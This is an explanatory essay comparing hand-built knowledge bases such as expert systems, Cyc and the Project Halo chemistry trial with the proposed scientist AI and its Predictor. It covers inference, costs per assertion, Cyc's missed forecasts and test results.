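# Lessons from Cyc and expert systems for AI world models written as readable statements

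## What is a hand-built knowledge base, and what is a scientist AI?

A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements from which a computer program reasons. Beginning in the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) wrote such statements by hand, and some of the resulting programs took over narrow tasks from specialists in chemistry, medicine and engineering. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators recently proposed the scientist AI, a system that would explain data with theories, answer questions with probabilities and pursue no goals of its own. Readable statements about the world are central to both. The hand-built systems kept theirs in a list, but the newest version of the scientist AI mostly doesn't use one, and whether the old failures recur in the new design depends largely on that difference.

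### Facts, rules and an inference engine

Every statement in a knowledge base is an assertion. Some assertions are facts, such as "the patient has a fever". Others are rules: if-then statements that let the program draw a conclusion, or take a step, when their conditions hold. Take a toy medical program with three rules, far too crude for any clinic:

1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then meningitis is possible.
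2. If meningitis is possible and the spinal fluid is cloudy, then bacterial meningitis is likely.
3. If bacterial meningitis is likely and the patient tolerates cephalosporins (a family of antibiotics), then recommend ceftriaxone.

A doctor types in four facts: fever, stiff neck, cloudy spinal fluid, and no trouble with cephalosporins. The inference engine, the part of the program that derives conclusions, compares these facts with the rules' conditions. Fever and stiff neck satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds "meningitis is possible" to the store. That new entry and the cloudy fluid satisfy rule 2, so the engine adds "bacterial meningitis is likely". Rule 3 then yields the drug recommendation. Programmers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question of which drug to recommend, finds that rule 3 could answer it, looks up rule 3's conditions, and works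 back until it reaches facts in the store or questions only the doctor can answer.

Since each step used a stored rule, the program can display the whole route to the doctor:

> The recommendation is ceftriaxone, by rule 3.
> Rule 3 applies because the patient tolerates cephalosporins (your entry) and bacterial meningitis is likely (rule 2).
> Rule 2 applies because the spinal fluid is cloudy (your entry) and meningitis is possible (rule 1).
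> Rule 1 applies because the patient has a fever and a stiff neck (your entries).

The engine contains no medical knowledge, so a programmer could replace the three rules with rules about pumps, and the same engine would diagnose pumps. All of the system's competence, and every limit on it, comes from the rules. If the doctor adds that the patient had a head injury last week, the recommendation stays the same because no rule covers head injuries.

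An expert system is a program that does a specialist's task using rules obtained from specialists, and a knowledge engineer is the person who turns what the specialists know into assertions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) identifies the first expert system as DENDRAL, which a Stanford team developed in the 1960s and 1970s to infer the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. Its success convinced researchers that expert performance needs a large body of explicit knowledge about one domain as well as a general method of inference. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, already learned some of its rules from examples. MYCIN, another Stanford program, applied the approach to bacterial infections with several hundred rules. Its builders later removed the medical content and kept the inference engine as an empty shell that could be used for other subjects, which made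 the method look like a product. During the 1980s new firms sold shells and specialised computers to run them, and large companies set up groups of knowledge engineers. In 1984 the Cyc project set out to write down common sense.

### Theories weighted by probability

The scientist AI comes out of a worry about safety. Developers train today's AI systems to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people reward, and Bengio's group argues that both kinds of training can instil goals that nobody chose. Its answer is a system built to explain the world and never to act on it. Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build one, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

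A few months earlier, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had sketched a design with two parts. The first, a world model, represents how the world is and how it works. To explain the data, it generates causal theories in the form of logical statements in natural or formal language. The second part, an inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions.

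The world model does not settle on a single theory. It gives each theory T a weight in light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data. P(T), the prior, falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The resulting weights form the posterior: the probabilities of the hypotheses after taking the data into account. To answer a question X with a candidate answer Y, the inference machine averages over theories:

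P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts certain harm from some action and the other predicts none. A program that picked one theory would report a probability of harm of either 1 or 0. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.5, which reflects the uncertainty and is more useful to anyone deciding whether to allow the action.

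The sum is hard to compute because it covers every combination of values the unstated variables could take. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a program calculating the probability of rain from wet grass has to consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else the question left unstated. Thirty unstated true-or-false variables have more than a billion combinations. Exact inference of this kind is in general NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No efficient method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can also be solved quickly.

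The design therefore trains a neural network to estimate the averaged answer, so most of the computing happens once, during training, instead of at every question. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large network. In their view, the knowledge is compact, but working out its consequences takes a lot of computing. This view is persuasive for Go and physics, where somebody has already found the short description, but it is much less clear whether hospitals, law or kitchens have one.

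### Statement-variables and contextualization

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the second, more formal account of the design. Its basic unit is the statement-variable, a true-or-false variable named by a sentence about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" doesn't name one because it is neither true nor false. "Red is the best color" doesn't either, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does. There are infinitely many statement-variables, and a query can combine them with "and" and "not".

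A neural network called the Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to its example statement about Montreal. A language model also computes probabilities, but it predicts which words come next in a text, so it can assign a high probability to a false sentence that people often repeat.

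The designers want to rewrite the training data before training the Predictor on it, so that the Predictor doesn't confuse what is true with what is often repeated. This step, called contextualization, turns each record into either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A communication act reports that a named source said something, with the place and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth accelerates upward enters the data as the fact that the society made this claim in 2025, while the claim itself stays an open hypothesis. Doubtful cases become communication acts by default.

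Separating facts from claims takes some judgement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but they also want the system to treat published scientific theories as claims that it need not accept. They leave the pipeline's designers to decide which scientific statements count as facts. They give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, so nobody can yet say how much human labour those decisions would take or how often an automatic procedure would get them wrong.

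Behind the Predictor stands a mathematical object, the causal model. It gives each variable v an equation

v = f(parents of v, noise)

in which the parents are the variable's direct causes and the noise stands for chance. "The grass is wet" might have "it rained" and "the sprinkler ran" as parents. With endlessly many variables, Bengio and colleagues note, a causal model "cannot be an explicit list of such equations". They suggest thinking of it as a computer program that takes a variable and produces its equation. The prior covers all such programs, with a preference for short ones, and conditioning on the contextualized data turns it into the posterior that the Predictor must approximate.

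### One claim, from a paper to a probability

Suppose a chemistry paper reports that compound C has property P. A knowledge engineer would read the paper, decide whether to believe it, and either enter "compound C has property P" or leave it out. Once the assertion is in an ordinary rule-based system, the inference engine treats it as true.

The scientist AI's entry for the paper is instead that these authors, in this journal, on this date, stated that compound C has property P. Nobody has to decide yet whether they were right. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes a few statements that could account for the record. One must be the claim itself, "compound C has property P". Others might be that the sample was impure or that the authors had a patent to defend. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these unobserved statements and adjusts its weights according to how well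 the statements explain what the sources wrote.

Some invented numbers show the arithmetic that a perfect Predictor would reproduce. Let the claim start at a probability of 0.2. Let a laboratory publish it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, since errors and wishful readings also reach print. After one paper the probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

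A second, independent paper raises the probability from 0.43 to about 0.69. But if the second group used the first group's sample and repeated its mistake, the second paper adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.43. The Explainer can propose the statement "both groups used the same sample". If the Predictor gives that statement an even chance of being true, the average of the two probabilities is 0.56.

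The Explainer also does this when the system is in use. The Predictor can return an estimate in a single pass through the network, or the Explainer can first propose several small sets of relevant statements. In the second case, the Predictor judges each set, and the system can average the results and print the statements next to the answer. The printout resembles the medical program's trace, but that trace is the entire derivation. The Explainer's statements are a sample from an enormous space of possible considerations, and the probability of each comes from a network that no one can read line by line.

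Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would learn about the compound itself, not just what chemists tend to write, because a single fact about C can explain many reports across authors, languages and decades. A model made only of people's utterances must account for each report separately, so a preference for short theories favours the fact. This argument is plausible for chemistry, where measurements constrain what people write. It is weaker where a shared rumour or a common textbook explains the reports just as briefly, and they call the point an assumption that needs testing.

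### What the design requires

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It states conditions under which a Predictor would be accurate and safe, and several of them bear directly on the comparison with older systems:

- The training objective must have exactly one best solution, the posterior itself.
- Training must use contextualized data only, and as the data grow they must reveal all that observation could reveal about the true causal model.
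- At least one causal model in the space that the prior covers must be correct.
- Every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that the laws that held in the data go on holding.
- Whenever a source asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its candidate explanations.
- No training signal may depend on what happens in the world as a result of the Predictor's answers.

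Bengio and colleagues also assume that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will understand sentences as people intend them. They cite the language skills of existing models as support and propose checks, such as whether a paraphrase or translation of a sentence gets the same probability. The accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. They grant that, for any real network, the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", so its probabilities for a statement and its negation need not add up to exactly one.

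### Stored statements and statements evaluated on demand

A knowledge base stores its statements as separate entries that an engineer can count, search, print and delete. The system can conclude only what follows from those statements, so the three-rule program above cannot answer a question about gallstones.

The Predictor holds no such collection. The network computes a probability for a statement only when a user or the Explainer writes it down. By definition, the Predictor returns a number between 0 and 1 for every query it accepts, including queries on which it had little training data. A separate layer of ordinary code decides whether to release or withhold the number. What the system has learned is spread over the network's weights, so there is no individual entry to delete.

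The system still has two explicit collections, but neither is the world model. The training data form a long list of readable records, mostly about who claimed what, and the Explainer produces short lists of statements as it works. The 2025 version was somewhat closer to the old idea, because a network generated readable pieces of causal models and the system trained its inference machine on them. The Predictor is formally defined as a function from queries to numbers, although LawZero still describes it as a "queryable" network of theories, which could suggest a stored library.

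Some researchers think this gives up too much. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that engineers can trust a device only if they have a manageable theory of how it works, so that they can generalize from a limited number of tests to all the untested cases. He holds that no such theory is possible for a neural network with billions of connection weights, so the world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software. His example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, nobody has grounds to trust it on the next pair of numbers.

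Worden's table is an explicit store of readable statements, but it fails his standard because nothing short and general connects its entries. A knowledge base with millions of loosely related assertions could fail for the same reason, though Worden does not pursue this implication. He also softens his objection to Bengio's plan by noting that checking a proof or a probabilistic inference is easier than finding one, so a neural network could propose candidates for conventional software to verify.

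Explicit stores can also hold probabilities. King describes how the robot scientist Adam held background knowledge and rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, ran its own laboratory experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis according to the results. A newer program, AlexNot, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain visual puzzles and keeps a weighted set of readable solutions. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports that AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of such puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and their best result came from combining AlexNot with a neural system. Yeast genes and puzzles are narrow domains, but these examples are enough to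 make the explicit version of a scientist AI worth considering. It would face the old difficulties in a different form from the version with a Predictor.

Hand-built knowledge bases were slow and expensive to fill, because the knowledge had to be extracted from experts and texts. The field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Programs were brittle, meaning they failed abruptly, often without warning, on cases their builders had not foreseen. Rules had exceptions, and those exceptions had exceptions. Large rule sets became hard to change. Assertions from different sources contradicted one another, and when builders corrected one belief, they still had to work out which others to revise. Designers disagreed about which basic categories to sort the world into. Using probabilities required extra numbers and extra computation. Even a knowledge base made entirely of readable sentences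 could grow too large for anyone to read.

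## What did Cyc cost, and what did it achieve?

Cyc was an attempt to overcome the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by sheer effort. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, started the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and led it until he died in 2023. He expected that once people had typed in enough common sense, a machine could learn the rest by reading.

### Why the knowledge was hard to get

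Experts often can't state what they know. A physician may recognise a disease at a glance without being able to list the signs that led to the diagnosis, so a knowledge engineer has to draw out the rules case by case. Whenever Cyc ran out of time on a problem, its engineers telephoned a specialist, asked how a person would solve it, and wrote the answer down as new assertions. Around 1990 the team estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and debugging.

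Translating an existing sentence into formal statements also takes work. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, describe trying to enter the encyclopedia sentence "Grebes have small wings" (grebes are diving birds). The wings might be short in absolute length, for a water bird, or compared with the rest of the grebe. The team found six readings, and each needed its own formal relation. The intended reading was the most complicated one, that the ratio of wing to body is small by the standards of water birds.

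The scarcest knowledge was the kind nobody writes down. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such facts out, so an engineer must notice each one without a text to copy from. This gap also matters for a scientist AI, because such an AI can learn facts too obvious to state only as hypotheses that help explain what people do say.

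### The bet of 1984

Liu's *Cyc*, a critical essay from April 2025 based on archives, traces Lenat's common-sense project back to two of his earlier programs, both of which had stalled. AM, Lenat's doctoral work of 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found the natural numbers and the primes, then got stuck in trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years in a row, although he credited himself with 60% of the first win. Eventually it too stopped finding anything new.

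Lenat concluded that people avoid this fate because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge. He compared building such a stock to priming a pump. At first people would enter everything by hand. As the knowledge base grew, the program would parse more English with less help, until it could learn by reading and conversation. After that it would run its own experiments.

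Under the 1985 plan, a small team would spend about three years encoding 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. For example, they could edit a copy of the entry for pewter to make one for Britannia metal. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues allowed a day for each. At 200 working days a year, the remaining articles would take about 150 person-years. They hoped to finish by 1993.

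The Cyc team's first worked example was a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel. Coke is hard, gray and porous. It remains when bituminous coal is heated without air, and it helps to extract metals from ore. The team made a record for coke with entries for its color, hardness and ingredients. They then needed dozens more records, one for every concept and every type of entry in the first. They also had to change "hard" to "hard for a solid fuel", because coke is soft compared with diamond.

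Next the team wrote down the article's unstated assumptions, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, that fuels store energy for later use, and that people run an industrial process only if its products are worth more than its inputs. Hardly any of this background was about coke, and much of it concerned economics and human motives.

The timetable depended on the hope that encyclopedia articles would eventually require little new background knowledge. In autumn 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number would drop to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They also wrote that a failure to converge would be "an interesting finding about common sense". The team never tested the guess cleanly, because by 1990 it had stopped working through the encyclopedia and was trying to encode what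 a reader must already know to understand an encyclopedia.

### Writing in one language, reasoning in others

Around the same time the team moved its assertions into CycL, a logical language. Liu illustrates it with simple cases such as these:

| CycL | English |
|---|---|
| `(#$isa #$Socrates #$MaleHuman)` | Socrates is a male human. |
| `(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)` | Dogs are mammals. |
| `(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))` | If something is human, it is mortal. |

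The relation `isa` places an individual in a class, while `genls` places one class inside another. The third line is a rule in which `?X` can stand for anything. Every assertion belongs to a microtheory, a named context whose assertions are consistent with each other under shared assumptions.

Ordinary sentences take more planning to write in CycL. To record that John gave Mary a book, users name the event, say `Event123`, and then state separately that its sender is John, its receiver is Mary and the object given is this book. One short sentence therefore takes several assertions, but users can keep adding facts about the event, such as that it happened in August, that it took place in a library and that it delighted John. A single relation between John, Mary and the book would leave no place for these details.

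CycL can also express beliefs about beliefs, and statements about relations themselves. This makes it convenient for people to use, but machines reason with it slowly. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, concede that an inference engine runs "much too slowly" on a logic that can express the full meaning of English. Even with unlimited time, no program can derive every valid conclusion in a logic that strong.

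Cyc's builders dealt with this by keeping knowledge at two levels. People write assertions in CycL at what the team called the epistemological level. A translator turns each assertion into one or more forms at the heuristic level, each suited to a particular fast reasoner. One such reasoner might handle only classes that exclude each other. A general prover would work out from the definition of exclusion, every time, that nothing can be both a dog and a cat, and then that no poodle is a cat. The specialized reasoner has these steps built in and applies them as soon as the pattern appears.

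By Lenat's count, Cyc had two such reasoners in 1986, 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. They post partial results to a shared workspace, where any other reasoner that recognises part of the problem can work on it. When one makes no progress, a slower, more general one takes over. The most general reasoner was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010.

This blurs the division between an engine without subject knowledge and a store that holds all of it. Many of the fast reasoners existed because somebody had studied one kind of problem and programmed a shortcut for it, so some of the work of entering knowledge had moved into the engine. A price per assertion leaves out what that work on the engine achieved.

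### The price of an assertion

Liu collected the figures that Lenat and his company, Cycorp, had disclosed over the decades. According to these figures, Cyc contained about 30 million assertions by 2022 and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Each assertion therefore cost about $6.70 on average and took about eight minutes of work, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

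The fall from 80 minutes to eight may not mean that the work became ten times faster, because the early figure was for a rule and most assertions are probably much simpler than that. In the mid-2000s Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups and attacks for the American government. An intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Most were simple facts, such as who belonged to which group and when. Liu puts Cycorp's labour at a steady $100,000 per person-year, or $50 an hour, so a simple fact of this kind cost at least 50 cents and a rule at the early rate about $67. If all 30 million assertions had been rules of that sort, they would have cost $2 billion.

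The average therefore depends mostly on the mix, so a falling average is weak evidence that common sense became easier to write down. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and 70 cents after 2015. One explanation is that the knowledge already in Cyc had begun to make new knowledge easier to add. Liu also offers another, that commercial projects add business rules the customer has already written down. The estimates don't fit together very well, because the average could be $6.70 only if assertions in the remaining years were very expensive.

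Other tallies give the same order of magnitude. *CYC*, the article in which Lenat listed his examples of common sense, reports about a million handcrafted axioms for a person-century of work, or 12 minutes per axiom. Lecture slides from the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give $120 million and 21 million axioms and rules as of June 2017, or $5.71 each. The slides also cite an early estimate that 250,000 rules and 350 person-years would be enough. By 2017, the estimated rule count was already too low by a factor of more than 80.

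Until 2018 hardly anyone had asked what such statements cost elsewhere. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Manitoba is part of Canada", and researchers call each link a triple. Heiko Paulheim, a computer scientist at Mannheim, took up the question of cost in his paper *How Much Is a Triple?* On the Computing Community Consortium (2018) blog, he remarked that the field had many measures of coverage and quality but had never analysed cost.

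Later knowledge graphs mostly avoided this expense by changing who did the work and what they wrote. Freebase, which Google bought in 2010, recruited volunteers and used a simple format so that they could contribute. Wikidata also relies on volunteers, and imports entire library catalogues. DBpedia uses software to extract facts from the structured parts of Wikipedia pages. These methods are cheap because somebody had already written the facts down in a regular form, so they offer little help with everyday knowledge that people rarely write down, such as facts about peanut butter and tables. A triple also contains less information than a CycL rule that holds for every human being, so comparing cost per statement overstates the graphs' advantage.

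### When would it learn by reading?

The spending made sense only if hand entry was temporary. Lenat and his colleagues several times gave dates when it would end, and Liu's essay lets readers compare those dates with what happened.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | The team gave up the article-by-article plan by 1990 |
| 1990 | The pump primed by 1995 | In 1995 people were still entering assertions by hand |
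| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 an automatic method produced correct CycL from English about half the time |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all human knowledge by 2011 | Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015 |

Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, and the 2001 forecast relied on internet volunteers adding 10 million assertions in the following year alone. Cycorp later released an online game in which players marked statements true or false. Liu found no evidence that OpenCyc or the game produced close to that many assertions, and Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

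Turning CycL into English had worked since the 1990s, because a program can fill in sentence patterns without resolving any ambiguity. Turning English into CycL held the project up, because English is ambiguous. In "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", grammar alone doesn't show whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure. Lenat had predicted that a large store of common sense would settle such cases. In 1994 he and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc's grammar module could handle about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*, but a program can parse a sentence without finding the right CycL assertion for it. Liu found only four published examples of Cycorp turning an English sentence into CycL, and all four were easy.

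By 2015 Lenat estimated that 95% of the groundwork was done for Cyc to take over adding knowledge itself. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he attributed a new commercial push to "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to add belonged to specialities such as finance or oncology. Yet in 2023 he and Marcus wrote that people still checked each axiom by hand before it was added. Games and language software had sped up the work, but Cyc still could not take it over, which had been the original purpose of the manual effort.

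In 1991 Lenat expected learning to replace manual entry once Cyc had about 10 million facts, but people were still entering facts by hand when Cyc passed that number. This is strong evidence against his forecast of how much knowledge would be enough, though it doesn't refute the idea that a learner needs a large store of background knowledge.

### Outside tests

Few independent researchers ever questioned Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, did so in a short session in 1994, and told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. Finney (2001) summarised Pratt's report in more detail in a message to a mailing list. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but could not rule out that bread was also a drink, because nobody had entered the rule that foods are not normally drinks. It linked lack of food to hunger, and starvation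 to death, but did not link hunger to starvation. It could rank the planets by size but had no figures for their sizes. Pratt barely started on the list of questions he had brought, because most were plainly beyond Cyc's abilities.

Finney concluded that each answer depended on whether someone had entered that particular fact. The knowledge base held about half a million rules then, a small fraction of its later size, and one short session can't show how well Cyc performs today. But the gaps are awkward because a person who knows the facts about bread can work out the rest without being told, while Cyc needed a separate general rule that no one had thought of.

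Cyc did much better in a 1998 test. The Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of material to encode, then asked them complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict between this result and Pratt's visit, reasoning that the Pentagon was testing how well a system combines facts its trainers have just entered, and that Cyc's staff had been practising this for years.

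Public benchmarks would have given stronger evidence of what Cyc achieved. Lenat often recommended one, the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Grammar alone can't identify the referent, so the task seems well suited to a store of common sense like Cyc's. Liu could not find a score for Cyc on this or any other public benchmark.

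The lack of public evidence troubled sympathisers as well as rivals. Liu quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour explicit knowledge in AI, as writing in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. A year later, Davis suggested that the company could design its own task, as long as Cyc clearly performed well on it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and says he never managed to use it.

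### Customers and defenders

Cycorp became a separate company in 1995 and, unlike most expert-system firms of the 1980s, has stayed in business. Wood's *The Cost of Common Sense* describes it ten years later as a firm of about 55 people that sold services mainly to pay for its research. About half its revenue then came from the American government. Later customers included Goldman Sachs, which used Cyc to monitor its computer systems and look for insider trading.

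Cyc's best-documented civilian project began around 2007 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. A researcher typed a phrase such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve". Cyc suggested CycL fragments that might match, and the researcher clicked on the right ones. Cyc then combined them into a database query and returned the answer with a justification.

Lenat said the project needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a percent of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already there. If that is right, it is the strongest evidence that the general knowledge base was useful, because a separate expert system would have needed those assertions written again. But the figure comes from Cyc's seller, and no one has published a comparison with an ordinary database built for the same job. Former employees, writing anonymously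 online, suspected that conventional tools could have produced most of the results on many projects, and said that programmers often hand-coded answers that Lenat believed Cyc had inferred. Liu, who repeats these remarks, calls them unverified rumours.

In Lenat's last paper, he and Marcus argue for Cyc on other grounds. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining each answer step by step, naming the source of every fact it used, withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives, and keeping track of what holds in which context. They argue that language models learn to produce plausible text, and describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received a convincing citation to an article that did not exist. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) had made a similar pitch to businesses.

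The complaints about chatbots date from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since, but the point about explanations has held up better. When Cyc answers from its assertions, its trace is the actual derivation, like the toy medical program's, and an auditor can follow each link to its source. This is an advantage over a neural network's explanation of its own answer, though it doesn't show how many questions Cyc can answer.

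Lenat and Marcus therefore proposed joining the two kinds of system, with language models perhaps translating English into CycL. Liu finds this hard to reconcile with Lenat's earlier position, which was always that translation requires common sense and that a neural network trained from scratch can't acquire any. If the networks can translate well enough to feed Cyc, at least one of those claims is wrong, and the case for entering common sense by hand is much weaker. A defender could answer that the networks need only produce drafts, which Cyc could check against its existing knowledge. Cyc would still need a trustworthy knowledge base for this, but people would no longer have to enter all of it by hand.

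In April 2025 Cycorp was still advertising Cyc to businesses. The company did not reply when Liu wrote to ask how large the knowledge base was, what a new entry cost, who was now in charge, and whether anyone had run Cyc on a public benchmark.

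## What did it cost to encode a science textbook?

In 2002 Cycorp joined the pilot of Project Halo, an outside trial whose organisers later published the questions, answers and marks. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, funded the project through his company Vulcan. He wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would contain much of the world's science, tutor students and help researchers. Vulcan first wanted to find out how much of a textbook existing methods could handle. A textbook looks like an easier target than common sense because the knowledge is already written down and organised.

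### Seventy pages of chemistry

The three teams were Cycorp, the German software firm Ontoprise, and SRI International, a Californian research institute working with the University of Texas and Boeing. Each had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. These covered part of the syllabus for the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which let American high-school students earn college credit. Vulcan chose topics such as reactions in water and chemical equilibrium partly because they required neither diagrams nor reasoning about uncertainty.

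Vulcan then locked the finished systems away and released 100 new questions. According to UT Austin's Knowledge Systems Group in *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a chemistry professor with long experience of AP tests had written them. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages by hand, and a panel checked that the translations neither added nor dropped information. Three chemists independently marked each of 168 answers 0, 0.5 or 1, and marked the explanation on the same scale.

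| Team | Answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes the SRI system and equates its 49% score with a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for credit at some good universities. The comparison is generous, since the exam covered only a small part of the syllabus and people had translated every question for the system. It scored 70% on the multiple-choice questions but only 35% on the free-form ones, which Vulcan had meant to be too hard.

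Cycorp's result casts some doubt on the idea that a large store of general knowledge makes each new subject easier to encode. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either rival's, but the team could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. Its low score was partly due to how the program presented its answers. It sometimes returned more than one letter on multiple-choice questions, which earned nothing, and some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages because they spelled out every step of arithmetic. Still, Ontoprise scored higher despite having started from an empty knowledge base.

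### The price of a page

The organisers and teams estimated that encoding had cost each team about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. SRI's labour records add up to 28 person-months, or about eight working days a page. Chemists spent six person-months condensing the pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws, still in English. Other specialists spent four months deciding how to represent things like reactions and solutions. Knowledge engineers then took 15 months to encode the list, and writing templates for the explanations took another three.

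The result was about 150 laws and 65 terms, so each cost more than $3,000. Cyc's average was $6.70 per assertion, but a single law could turn into as many as 40 rules, and the price included the explanations and a set of test cases that the team ran every day.

*Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry* (Angele, Moench and colleagues, 2003) reports that Ontoprise used two person-years where each rival used four (SRI's 28 months seem to cover only the knowledge base). It also says that encoding knowledge was "just" ten times as expensive as writing the text. Somebody might pay that for a textbook that thousands of students use every year, but it was far too expensive for research papers. MEDLINE, a database of medical publications, was then growing by 2,000 items a day, and at ten pages an item, encoding them all would have cost $200 million a day.

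### One sentence about precipitates

One of the laws on the SRI chemists' list is that a precipitate forms when a reaction has at least one insoluble product. A precipitate is a solid that drops out of a liquid. An exam question asked what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide, and a student who has read the chapter will answer that nickel hydroxide precipitates. To get a program from the law to that answer, the engineers also had to supply the following:

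1. Nickel nitrate is Ni(NO₃)₂ and sodium hydroxide is NaOH. Both are ionic compounds, meaning that they consist of positive and negative ions.
2. When two ionic compounds react, they swap partners. The products here are nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. "Insoluble" means insoluble in water. The law doesn't name a liquid.
4. Whether an ionic compound dissolves in water depends on which ions it contains. A table elsewhere in the textbook gives the combinations, and nickel with hydroxide is one that doesn't dissolve.

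SRI's system had all of this, answered correctly and printed the steps. It lacked a fifth assumption, that the chemicals start in solution. The simplified version of the rule that Barker and colleagues print defines a precipitate as any insoluble chemical that results from a reaction. Read literally, that includes the oxide left over from burning iron in oxygen, although no liquid is involved. A careful chemist would also add a condition about quantity, because even a nearly insoluble compound stays dissolved if there is little enough of it.

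The missing assumption did cause trouble elsewhere in the exam. The engineers had assumed that any question calling for an ionic equation would be about chemicals in solution, but one question described a chemical heated to 300 °C. They hadn't noticed they were making this assumption, so reading the textbook more slowly would probably not have helped them.

### Where the marks went

Before the exam, the teams agreed on a list of ways in which such systems fail, and afterwards they tried to assign every lost mark to one of them. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004), in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, found the list useful for comparing the three systems but its categories too coarse and imprecise. The teams' own accounts still give a fairly clear picture of why the systems lost marks.

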